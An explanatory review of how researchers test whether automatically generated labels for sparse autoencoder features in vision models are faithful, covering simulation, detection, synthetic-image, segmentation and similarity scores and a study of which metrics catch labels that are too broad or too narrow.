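# Faithfulness of automatically generated labels for vision dictionary features

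## What makes a vision feature's label faithful?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a larger model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. An SAE trained on an image model can have tens of thousands of features, too many to study by hand, so software writes a short text label for each one, such as "dog" or "shades of red". A label is faithful if it applies to the images that activate the feature and not to others. People who audit image models use these labels to learn what a model has picked up from its training data, so unfaithful labels can mislead them.

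### From an image to a feature

Most image encoders in this field are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the architecture behind language models, could work directly on a sequence of image patches. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, converts each square into a vector, and runs the vectors through a stack of layers. It also adds a vector that belongs to no patch, called the class token, which training turns into a representation of the whole image (*Vision Transformers*, a 2022 survey). Where an encoder has no class token, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, average the patch vectors to summarize the image. The number of patches varies widely. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features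 via Steering*, used one encoder that yields 256 vectors per image and another that yields 4,096.

A neuron is one of the model's own activation values, such as a single coordinate of an activation vector. Researchers labelled neurons long before they labelled SAE features, and found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions spread across many neurons.

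An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Let $e$ be one vector from the encoder, for a patch or for the whole image. The SAE computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

The first line encodes $e$ as a list $z$ with one entry per feature, called the feature's activation. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ sets most of its results to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few. The second line decodes $z$ into $\hat{e}$ by adding up the features' decoder vectors, each weighted by its feature's activation. Each decoder vector is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and a direction in the model's own activation space. Training pushes $\hat{e}$ to be close to $e$ and $z$ to be mostly zeros.

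That method doesn't involve words or human concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues stress that sparsity and good reconstruction do not theoretically guarantee features that a person would recognise. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that researchers must test whether features match human concepts rather than assume it from the design.

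Because $z$ is sparse, a typical feature is inactive on almost every image. Its activation frequency is the share of images, or of patches, on which it is active. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) built an SAE with 30,000 features on the class token of CLIP, a model that places images and matching texts close together in one vector space. They allowed 64 features to be active per image, so the average feature is active on about 0.2% of images, or one in 470. Individual features can be far from this average. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports one feature that is active on 99.3% of 500,000 samples and another, for a raised half of the diaphragm, that is active on 159 of them.

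A feature's frequency depends on whether one counts images or patches. A feature that is active on a single patch of every image has a frequency of 100% by images but, with 256 patches per image, 0.4% by patches. Methods also differ in how they reduce patch activations to one number per image. Chiaburu and colleagues take the largest patch activation for their image-level metrics, while Ferrando and colleagues take the mean. A watermark that covers two patches in a corner can dominate the maximum but barely affect the mean. The choice therefore affects which images activate the feature most, and most labelling starts from those images.

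Software makes labels in three main ways. CLIP retrieval averages the CLIP vectors of a feature's top-activating images and picks, from a fixed list, the word whose text vector best matches that average. Dreyer and colleagues label their features this way. Captioning gives the top-activating images to an image-to-text model (the explainer), which describes what they have in common. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) passes the 25 strongest images for each feature to GPT-5.5. In intervention, Ferrando and colleagues feed the encoder a blank white image, add the feature's decoder vector to its activations, and prompt the attached language model to describe the picture.

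### A label is a prediction

Labels can be tested the same way regardless of the method that produced them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a neuron or an SAE feature as a function that takes an image and returns a number, and the label as a human-readable approximation of that function. The label is faithful to the extent that someone who has it, but has no access to the activations, could work out which images in a new set activate the feature.

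The test uses two lists built from a probe dataset. One holds the feature's activation on each image, and the other records whether the label applies to each image, according to a person, a model or existing annotations. Most scores need a yes or no in both lists, so the evaluator picks a cut-off for "active". For neurons, this is often the top few per cent of activations. For SAE features, any activation above zero can count, the rule Klotz and colleagues use.

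Let the label be the prediction and the activation be the truth. Every image then falls into one of four boxes.

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Label applies | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Label does not apply | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The standard scores follow from the counts:

- Precision is TP / (TP + FP): of the images the label applies to, the share that activate the feature.
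- Recall is TP / (TP + FN): of the images that activate the feature, the share the label applies to.
- F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- Intersection over union (IoU) is TP / (TP + FP + FN). It always ranks labels in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU).

Correlation is the Pearson coefficient between the two lists. It ranges from −1 to 1 and needs no cut-off, so it also reflects whether the label applies most clearly where the feature is most active.

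Which list counts as the truth is a convention, and papers differ on it. Klotz and colleagues start from a human-annotated attribute, such as a striped belly, and look for the features that detect it. They treat the annotation as the truth and the feature as the prediction, which swaps precision and recall, so their "precision" is recall in the sense above. F1, IoU and correlation are the same under either convention. Precision and recall figures from different papers can be compared only after checking which convention each paper uses.

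Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical neuron that is active only on pets. The probe dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. The paper gives precision, recall and IoU for four candidate labels; the F1 and correlation values follow from the same counts.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
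|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | undefined |

The label "dog" has perfect precision because the neuron is active on both images it applies to. Its recall is two thirds because the neuron is also active on the cat, which the label misses. The label "animal" has perfect recall because it applies to all three images that activate the neuron, but its precision is one half because it also applies to the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Its correlation with the neuron's activity is undefined because the label applies to every image and so never varies.

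"Animal" and "pet" have equal recall, and "dog", "cat" and "pet" have equal precision, so neither metric alone is enough to single out "pet" as the best label. F1 and IoU are both highest for "pet", which is partly why Oikarinen and colleagues, who tested 18 metrics, prefer them.

"Dog or cat" would score exactly as well as "pet" on the six pictures in this example. If the set also included a photograph of a pet rabbit that left the neuron inactive, "pet" would no longer have perfect precision, but "dog or cat" still would. A score therefore depends on the probe dataset as well as on the label and the feature.

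### Plausibility, single meaning and effect

Faithfulness is easy to mix up with three other things that people want from a label or a feature.

A label can sound right without being faithful. If someone looks at a handful of images that activate a feature and agrees that the label fits, they have checked only something close to recall on a small sample. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes a CLIP feature that was active on varied Brazilian scenes, including the flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on the Argentinian flag or Machu Picchu. The researchers then searched for a counterpart in DINOv2, an image model trained without text. One feature was active on their Brazilian pictures, and "Brazil" would have been a natural label for it, but its top-activating images in ImageNet were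 of lamps.

Another is whether the feature has one meaning. This is a property of the feature and can be measured without a label. The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, for example, measures how similar the images that strongly activate a feature are to one another. A feature with one clear meaning can have a wrong label, and a label that lists unrelated things, such as "dogs, or handwritten numbers", can be faithful. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for evaluating feature descriptions in language models, allows a feature to cover several unrelated topics as long as the description covers all of them.

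The last question is whether the feature affects the model's output. An encoder can represent something that the final classification hardly uses. Stevens and colleagues test for an effect by changing one feature's activation, decoding into the model's activation space and comparing the outputs before and after. The tests in the previous section can't show whether a feature has such an effect, because they involve only images and activations.

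Puri and colleagues use "faithfulness" for this last property, how far changing a feature can push a model to produce more text about the labelled concept. A label can therefore score well on their measure and badly in the pets table, or the reverse, without either score being wrong.

### Labels for inputs and labels for outputs

The disagreement arises because a label can describe either what activates a feature (an input-based label) or what changes in the model's output when the feature becomes more active (an output-based label). Oikarinen and colleagues regard finding these two kinds of label as separate problems that may need separate methods. They think an ideal account of a neuron would cover both, perhaps with two different labels.

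Most of the evidence on how much a feature's effect can differ from what activates it comes from language models. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war. Together, these two facts give the feature's actual role, in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In the paper's experiments, labels written from a feature's strongest inputs were usually better than labels written from its outputs at describing what activates it, and worse at describing its effect, often by wide margins. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more extreme case, a feature that makes the model produce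 words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features from every layer of two Gemma 2 language models on how well they track the input and how directly they affect the output. Features rarely scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, features tended to track the input and have almost no direct effect on the output, and in the last third the pattern reversed. *From Input to Output* (2026) tries to cover both roles in one description of the form "in this context, the feature promotes that output", and requires evidence for each part.

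It is less clear how much of this carries over to image models. An image encoder does not produce words, so "output" has to mean something downstream of it, such as a class score or an attached language model's caption. Labels made by intervention are partly output-based and partly input-based. Ferrando and colleagues obtain them from an effect of the intervention, the language model's description of a blank image, but score them largely as input-based labels, by checking whether they fit the images and regions that activate the feature. By that test, an intervention label is faithful in the same sense as a caption.

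### Searching labels for shortcuts

The distinctions matter most to people who use labels to look for shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, like a watermark or the background behind an animal.

Dreyer and colleagues found that a skin lesion classifier relied partly on background colour. They trained a simple classifier to separate melanoma from other lesions using image vectors from WhyLesion-CLIP, a medical version of CLIP. They then used an SAE to split those vectors into features and estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's output. Two of the most influential features responded to a red or pink hue in the background, and contributed 4.9% and 2.8% of the output on average. When the researchers added red to the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on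 other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Redness was pushing the classifier towards "not melanoma", a dangerous error because it means missing a cancer. They then trained a second classifier with random variation along the red feature's direction, and the loss in melanoma accuracy under added red shrank from 20.6 points to 5.1.

The estimate of each feature's contribution established that the classifier used the red features, which the labels alone could not have shown, and the altered pictures confirmed it. In the second classifier, one of the red features counted as evidence for melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider that legitimate if the redness is in the lesion itself, where it is a medical sign, but redness around the lesion is a shortcut. A label like "shades of red" covers both, so a reader could not tell which one the feature detects.

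An auditor who already knows which misleading cue a model relies on doesn't need labels. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a procedure that splits the training images by whether the cue is present, finds the features that are more active on average when it is, and sets them to zero. Labels are useful when nobody knows what to look for. The auditor then reads thousands of them, or searches them for words like "watermark" and "background", and opens only the features whose labels look suspicious. A label that is too broad wastes some of the auditor's time, but one that names the wrong thing makes them miss the feature entirely.

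Ferrando and colleagues captioned one feature's top-activating images and got the label "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms." When they intervened on the same feature, they got a description of thin, intertwining branches with berries. They judge that the caption focused on the bird because birds kept appearing in the images. Someone auditing a bird classifier for background shortcuts would see the word "bird" and not investigate the feature further. Published scores may not reveal the problem either. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which tests how well explanations of SAE features predict activations, discards features that are more active on backgrounds before it samples the 1,000 features for each test, so its results leave out the features this auditor most needs to find.

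## How can a label be tested automatically?

Filling in the pets table requires deciding whether the label applies to each picture. A person can do this for six pictures, but an SAE with 10,000 features and 200 test images per feature requires two million decisions, so researchers use other models to make them. A model can use the label to predict activations or to sort images into active and inactive. It can also generate images of what the label describes, or outline it in a photograph. The model's mistakes affect the label's score.

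### Simulation

Simulation was first used to test labels in language models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and to test those labels. GPT-4 first received text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation of each token (a word or part of a word), and wrote a short label. It then received the label and new excerpts without activations, and predicted each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The label's score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations.

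Bills and colleagues at OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Even high-scoring labels can be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the labels of the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained. These labels had a precision of 0.64, so about a third of the inputs they picked out did not activate the neuron.

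Another worry is that GPT-4 both writes and grades the labels, so a label could score well because GPT-4 can decipher it even though people can't. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues therefore checked that people also preferred the high-scoring labels.

With images, the simulator has to predict activations for patches, which language models do badly. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) tried GPT-4o, but it could not keep track of which patch was where. They replaced it with Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names. Patches inside the outline count as 1 and patches outside as 0, and the score is the correlation of these values with the real activations. The mean score was 0.160 on 800 neurons that respond mainly to images.

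Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o write labels from five randomly chosen images instead of five that strongly activate the neuron. Those labels scored 0.140. In both cases GPT-4o could see which patches were active, so even the random images gave it some information. Still, either random images are almost as informative as the strongest ones, which would be surprising, or this test is too coarse to detect much of the difference. For neurons that respond to text, switching to random images lowered the score from 0.240 to 0.149.

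One can also drop the patches and simulate a single activation per image. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, did this with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. For a label $c$ and an image $x$, the simulator computes

$$P(c \mid x) = \text{sigmoid}\big(a\, E_T(c) \cdot E_I(x) + ab\big)$$

Here $E_T(c)$ is the label's text vector and $E_I(x)$ is the image's vector. Fitting the constants $a$ and $b$ to ImageNet's class annotations brings $P$ close to the probability that a person would find $c$ in the picture. The image vectors need computing only once, so testing a new label takes almost no compute. This let Oikarinen and Weng score each label on 10,000 images, whereas Bills and colleagues had used five to ten excerpts. *LINE* (2026), which introduces a new way of labelling neurons, still uses the method for evaluation.

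In a ResNet-50 image classifier, three existing labelling methods had mean correlations between simulated and real activations of 0.09 to 0.19. Oikarinen and Weng's labels, which are weighted lists of up to ten concepts, reached 0.38. Oikarinen and Weng then replaced the real activations with the simulated ones and measured the change in the classifier's loss. A score of 1 means a perfect substitute, and 0 means no better than always using the neuron's average activation. The best of the older methods scored 0.02 and the weighted lists scored 0.07. A label can therefore predict a neuron's activations fairly well and still reproduce very little of the neuron's effect on the network.

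A simulator that works on whole images also has no information about where in an image the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on branches, and most of the branches in the probe dataset have birds on them. The labels "bird" and "branch" then match nearly the same photographs and get nearly the same score.

### Simulating SAE features patch by patch

Chiaburu and colleagues returned to patches, and by their own account were the first to give vision SAEs a simulation score. They translate the pictures into text so that a language model can do both jobs:

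1. They train an SAE on the patch vectors of an image encoder.
2. They cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid. LLaVA 1.5, an image-to-text model, describes the texture, shapes and colours in each of the 16 cells.
3. For each feature, they find the ten images with the highest average activation. Gemma, a language model, receives the cell captions of five of them, each with the cell's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes one sentence about what activates the feature.
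4. Gemma then receives that sentence and the captions of ten other images: the remaining five strong ones and five random ones. It predicts the activation of all 160 cells.
5. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Gemma never receives a picture. One feature's label says roughly that it responds to green vegetation, especially the texture and veins of leaves and grass. The label scored a high 0.76, but one of the cells that Gemma had to explain had an activation of 6 and a caption about a blue and white sky. A leaf in the same list also had a 6, and grass had a 5. Either the caption was wrong or the label leaves out something that activates the feature, and the score can't distinguish the two. The simulator also predicted 8s and 9s for several cells whose real activation was 5. Correlation hardly penalises this, because two lists can rise and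 fall together even when their values differ.

Chiaburu and colleagues ran the procedure on 27 combinations of three SAE types, three encoders and three image collections. The mean score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The averages in the last column are calculated from their published figures.

| SAE type | Share of features active on a patch | Range of mean scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (sets negative values to zero) | about 50% | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.26 |
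| TopK (keeps a fixed number of the largest) | about 20% | 0.02 to 0.16 | 0.08 |
| MP (picks features one at a time) | 0.8% | 0.28 to 0.43 | 0.35 |

Two of these SAE types, each with 12,288 features, are barely sparse. The vanilla SAEs use about 6,000 features per patch and the TopK SAEs about 2,500, while Dreyer and colleagues' SAE used 64 out of 30,000 per image. A short sentence is unlikely to cover a feature that is active on half of all patches, so the MP rows are the best guide to how well labels do on features of the usual, sparser kind. Density can't fully explain the scores, though, since the vanilla SAEs are denser than the TopK ones and score higher.

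The averages also leave out many features. The researchers considered only features that were active on more than 320 grid cells, then kept the 200 with the highest average activation. Some of those later dropped out because they had no score. With the MP SAE on SigLIP vectors and bird photographs, this happened to 36 of the 200 features. Their real and predicted activations were all zero, which leaves the correlation undefined, so these correct predictions did not count toward the average.

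As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the cells and reran the test on one vanilla SAE. The mean score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the scores come from the match between captions and activations, not from some regularity that Gemma could exploit without that match. The control doesn't show how well a wrong label would score, because it shuffled the captions and not the labels. Giving each feature its neighbour's label would have tested that directly.

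The researchers also surveyed people about two features from an MP SAE, one that responds to branches and one that responds to water. Sixteen participants with usable answers saw pictures with the activations printed on them, wrote down what the two features respond to, and predicted the activations on new pictures. The researchers scored each picture once from Gemma's predictions and once from the participants', and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.62. This correlation covers only 14 pictures, because the feature was inactive everywhere on the other six. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.13 to 0.87.

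In the survey, pictures that were hard for people tended to be hard for Gemma. This doesn't establish that the score would separate good labels from bad ones as people do. Testing that would take many features with labels of varying quality, and the survey had only two features, both easy. Gemma scored 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, against a mean of 0.35 for that SAE, though the survey used a coarser, three-level scale. Participants averaged lower than Gemma on both, at 0.51 and 0.63.

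### Why simulation disagrees with other metrics

Chiaburu and colleagues tested whether the simulation score agrees with other measures of SAE interpretability that need no labels. Across the 27 combinations, they compared it with reconstruction quality, sparsity, the monosemanticity score and three measures of the dictionary's structure. Neither the simulation score nor the monosemanticity score correlated strongly (beyond ±0.6) with each other or with any other measure. Only three pairs of measures did, all among sparsity and the structural measures, and only one of those correlations was in the direction that theory predicts.

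Their conclusion is that no single metric can verify that a vision SAE is interpretable. That is probably right, but the disagreement between simulation and monosemanticity has a partly mechanical cause. They compute a feature's monosemanticity as

$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{l \neq i} a_i\, a_l\, S_{il}$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$. The sum runs over all pairs of images, and the formula divides by the number of all pairs. A pair adds nothing if the feature is inactive on either image. A feature that is active on a tenth of the images therefore can't score above about 0.01, even if those images are identical. The MP SAEs, which are by far the sparsest, got the lowest monosemanticity in every comparison and the highest simulation scores on average. Some of the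 disagreement may say more about how often features are active than about what they mean.

### Detection

Predicting the strength of every activation is difficult, and it may be the wrong test of a label for an SAE feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, and Northwestern University argue that a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier. In the SAEs they studied, a feature is active on less than 0.01% of the relevant text, so most of the variation in its activation is between zero and not zero. A label that correctly predicts whether the feature is active therefore accounts for most of the variation, even if it doesn't predict how strong each activation is.

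In their detection test, a language model receives the label and a batch of held-out text excerpts, and predicts whether the feature is active on each one. The researchers used 100 excerpts that activate the feature and 100 that do not. They took the active ones in equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

Labels that an explainer wrote from the strongest examples alone were better than other labels at rejecting inactive text, but they missed many weaker activations. A test that uses only the strongest examples would not have caught this common fault.

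Detection is also cheaper than simulation. With Llama 70B as the judge, the researchers put the cost of scoring 100,000 features at \$588 for detection, against \$3,600 and \$18,700 for the two forms of simulation. Detection scores agreed with people's ratings of 81 labels almost as well as simulation scores did, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60.

Giving the judge pictures instead of text adapts detection to image features and removes the captioner. Chiaburu and colleagues themselves note that recent vision-language models could do the explaining and the simulating without captions.

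A yes or no for a whole image doesn't show which part activates the feature, so "bird" and "branch" are as hard to separate here as in whole-image simulation. For text, the same researchers address this problem with fuzzing, in which they mark certain tokens in an excerpt and ask the judge whether the marks fit the label. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, at 0.69. The obvious counterpart for images would be to highlight patches.

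The result also depends on which inactive images go into the test. In the pets example, "animal" would pass as easily as "pet" if all the inactive images showed cars and buildings. Random images rarely include near misses like the bear or the flamingo, and the EleutherAI researchers say they still need to improve how their tests choose inactive examples.

### Synthetic images

The tests so far check whether a label applies to existing images. A test can also start from the label and generate images that fit it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test for neurons in image models. A text-to-image model generates a set of pictures from the label, 50 in the paper's experiments, using a prompt such as "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The researchers then run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the model under study,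 record the neuron's activations, and compare the two groups using two scores.

Let $b$ stand for the activations on the $m$ synthetic pictures and $a$ for those on the $n$ control photographs. Then

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{a} \sum_{b} \mathbf{1}[a < b] \qquad \text{MAD} = \frac{\bar b - \bar a}{\text{sd}(a)}$$

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic picture activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control photograph. A useless label gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. MAD, the mean activation difference, is the gap between the two groups' mean activations, measured in standard deviations of the control group. AUC depends only on the ranking, so a few extreme activations can't distort it. However, it stops rising once every synthetic picture activates the neuron more than every photograph, while MAD keeps rising as the gap widens.

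Kopf and colleagues checked the test on neurons whose meaning they knew. Each neuron in a classifier's output layer stands for one class, so the class name is the right label. Across four classifiers, the right labels got a mean AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen labels got 0.44 to 0.49. Synthetic pictures activated the output neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class.

Kopf and colleagues then scored three labelling methods on neurons in inner layers, where the correct labels are unknown. CLIP-Dissect, which picks labels by CLIP retrieval, got AUCs between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which picks them from a dataset's annotations, got 0.73 to 0.96. MILAN, which generates free-form descriptions, got 0.44 to 0.65, close to chance. Part of that gap comes from the test. It reports AUC, which favours INVERT because INVERT chooses the label with the highest AUC on real images.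 It also relies on an image generator, which can't usefully draw labels like "white areas" or "similar patterns" that MILAN often produces. Kopf and colleagues reply that a label should be understandable, and that one nobody could picture is a poor label anyway. That is fair for "similar patterns" but less convincing for textures and colours, which many features respond to and which are a large part of what an auditor looks for.

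A high score means that pictures of the labelled thing activate the neuron, but it doesn't rule out that other things do too. The label "dog" would score very well for the pets neuron, because every synthetic picture of a dog would activate it, and the procedure would not reveal that cats also do.

Image generators also add things that the prompt doesn't mention. A picture of a bird usually includes a branch, and a picture of a fish usually includes water. The feature that Ferrando and colleagues examined seems to respond to branches, but its caption was about a bird on a branch amidst blossoms. Pictures generated from that caption would contain many branches and would probably activate the feature strongly, so the misleading label could score well.

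### Overlap and similarity

Segmentation tests are strongest at checking location. The idea goes back to Network Dissection (2017), which compared the region where a neuron is active with regions that people had outlined and named. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two regions over the whole dataset, and the method only works for concepts that people have outlined. Newer versions use a model to outline the region from the label, so they can test any text.

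Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, applied this to 5,000 SAE features. A small language model first shortens the label, for example reducing a sentence about a feature that activates on train tracks to "Train tracks". A segmentation model then outlines everything in the image that fits the short label. The researchers convert the feature's activation map to a binary mask, compute its IoU with the segmentation mask, and average the result over the feature's five top-activating images.

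The mean IoU was 0.20, forty times the random baseline of 0.005 but low for a score that can reach 1. The labels seem to have been better than that. In a check by Zhang and colleagues, human judges rated the labels a match for the active regions in 75% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 89%. A correct label can have a low IoU because the feature may be active on only part of the object. If a dog covers 100 patches and the feature is active on 25 of them and nowhere else, the IoU is 0.25 even though the label "dog" is correct. IoU also varies with the kind of concept, averaging 0.39 for materials and 0.10 for colours.

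Labels such as "blurry photograph" and "taken at night" describe the whole picture, so there is no region for a segmentation model to outline.

An even simpler test is CLIP similarity, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the label and its vectors for the feature's top-activating images. Ferrando and colleagues first mask each image so that only the region where the feature is active counts. The test takes little compute, but its scores fall in a narrow range. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, which multiply the cosine by 100, the labels averaged 23.6 and random images 18.2. For colour labels, the averages were 20.3 and 19.6. A small difference between two labels' scores is therefore weak evidence that one label is better.

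The EleutherAI researchers have a similar test for text, which compares a label's vector with the vectors of excerpts. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, about half that of detection. CLIP similarity also unfairly favors labels that CLIP itself chose, because the same kind of model then both chooses and scores them.

Another limitation of overlap and similarity is that researchers usually compute them only on top-activating images. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall. Ferrando and colleagues also use top-activating images, but take them from a separate test set, so a label can't score well just by describing the images it was generated from.

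### How errors add up

Each of these procedures is a chain of models, and a weak model anywhere in the chain lowers the score just as a bad label does. In Chiaburu and colleagues' procedure, a captioner turns the picture into text, an explainer turns captions into a label, and a simulator turns the label and more captions into numbers. If each step preserved its input with a correlation of 0.7, and the errors of different steps were independent, the correlations would multiply to give a final score of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, which is close to the mean that the MP SAEs got. Real errors are not independent, but the example illustrates how moderate losses at each step could produce the published scores even if every feature had one clear meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues concede that they can't tell how much of a low score comes from the features themselves.

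Chiaburu and colleagues kept the SAE, the encoder and the images fixed and changed only the version of Gemma that writes the labels and simulates the activations. The mean score rose from 0.20 with the smallest version to 0.35 with a 12-billion-parameter one, then fell to 0.33 with the largest. Differences of this size between two papers may therefore reflect only their choice of models. The captioner is also a weak point. The most common words in the labels are generic, and Chiaburu and colleagues suspect that this lowers the quality of the simulation.

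Errors can also raise a score. If the explainer and the simulator share a misunderstanding, a wrong label can predict the activations well. Oikarinen and Weng recommend different models for the two jobs for this reason, whereas Chiaburu and colleagues used the same one for both. The captioner creates a similar problem because its captions are used both to generate the label and to score it. If LLaVA calls every out-of-focus green background "grass", the label will mention grass, as will the captions of new images that activate the feature. The label will then score highly even though the feature may respond to blur.

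An evaluator can look for these faults by swapping one model at a time. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced their simulator with one from a different family, the ranking of the labelling methods stayed the same. It also helps to test on units whose correct labels are known, as Kopf and colleagues did with the output layer, although drawing a class like "submarine" is much easier than describing most SAE features.

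A ranking of labeling methods can hold across different judges and still reverse when the kind of test changes. Ferrando and colleagues had the same explainer label the same features of Gemma 3's image encoder from top-activating images shown in two ways, either with the inactive patches blacked out or with a heatmap over the whole image. The heatmap labels scored higher on synthetic images, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.72. The labels from blacked-out images scored slightly higher on overlap, with an IoU of 0.21 against 0.20, and on CLIP similarity. A likely reason is that an explainer that sees the whole scene describes more of it. Given such a label, an image generator recreates the scene, including the part that activates the feature, but a segmentation model outlines too much.

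## Which scores catch a label that is too broad or too narrow?

Ferrando and colleagues' heatmap labels did better than other labels on one test and worse on another, so a ranking of labels is only as reliable as the score that produced it. A label can be too broad, as "animal" is for the pets neuron, or too narrow, as "dog" is. Many published scores barely change in response to one of these errors. Oikarinen and colleagues showed this by deliberately damaging correct labels and checking whether each metric's score fell.

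### One formula for 19 studies

The comparison is possible because the evaluations in 19 published studies, which look very different, can all be written in the same form. For a neuron or feature $k$ and a label $t$,

$$\text{score} = s_M(a_k, c_t)$$

Here the activation vector $a_k$ holds the unit's activation on each image, the concept vector $c_t$ holds the probability that the label applies to each image, and $M$ is the metric that compares them. The studies differ in their metric, the source of $c_t$, the probe dataset, and whether an entry stands for a whole image, a pixel or a token. Network Dissection takes $c_t$ from outlines drawn by people and uses IoU as the metric. OpenAI's simulation test takes $c_t$ from GPT-4's predicted activations and uses correlation. CoSy sets $c_t$ to 1 for every picture generated from the label and 0 for every control photograph.

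The area under the ROC curve (AUC) can be computed in two directions, which fail in opposite ways. CoSy's version, described earlier, compares the activations of images with and without the label. The other is the probability that an active image has a higher value in $c_t$ than an inactive one. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version AUC and CoSy's version inverse AUC.

### Damaging a correct label

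The missing-labels test makes a correct label too narrow. For each image the label applies to, the test deletes the label's entry with probability one half.

The extra-labels test makes the label too broad. It keeps the label on the $\lVert c_t \rVert_1$ images that already have it and adds it to each of the other images with probability $\lVert c_t \rVert_1 / (n - \lVert c_t \rVert_1)$, where $n$ is the total number of images. On average, this doubles the number of labelled images.

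A sound metric should give a label a lower score if it is made too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested both cases, with all metrics on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

They ran the tests on eight groups of real units: output and hidden neurons of image classifiers, detectors of bird attributes, and output neurons of two GPT-2 language models. They also simulated neurons that match a concept exactly, with activation frequencies from 0.01% to 49.9%. For 14 of the 18 metrics, the table gives the share of real units whose score fell, averaged over the eight groups.

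| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
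| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Inverse AUC (CoSy) | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
| Mean activation difference (MAD) | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fail |

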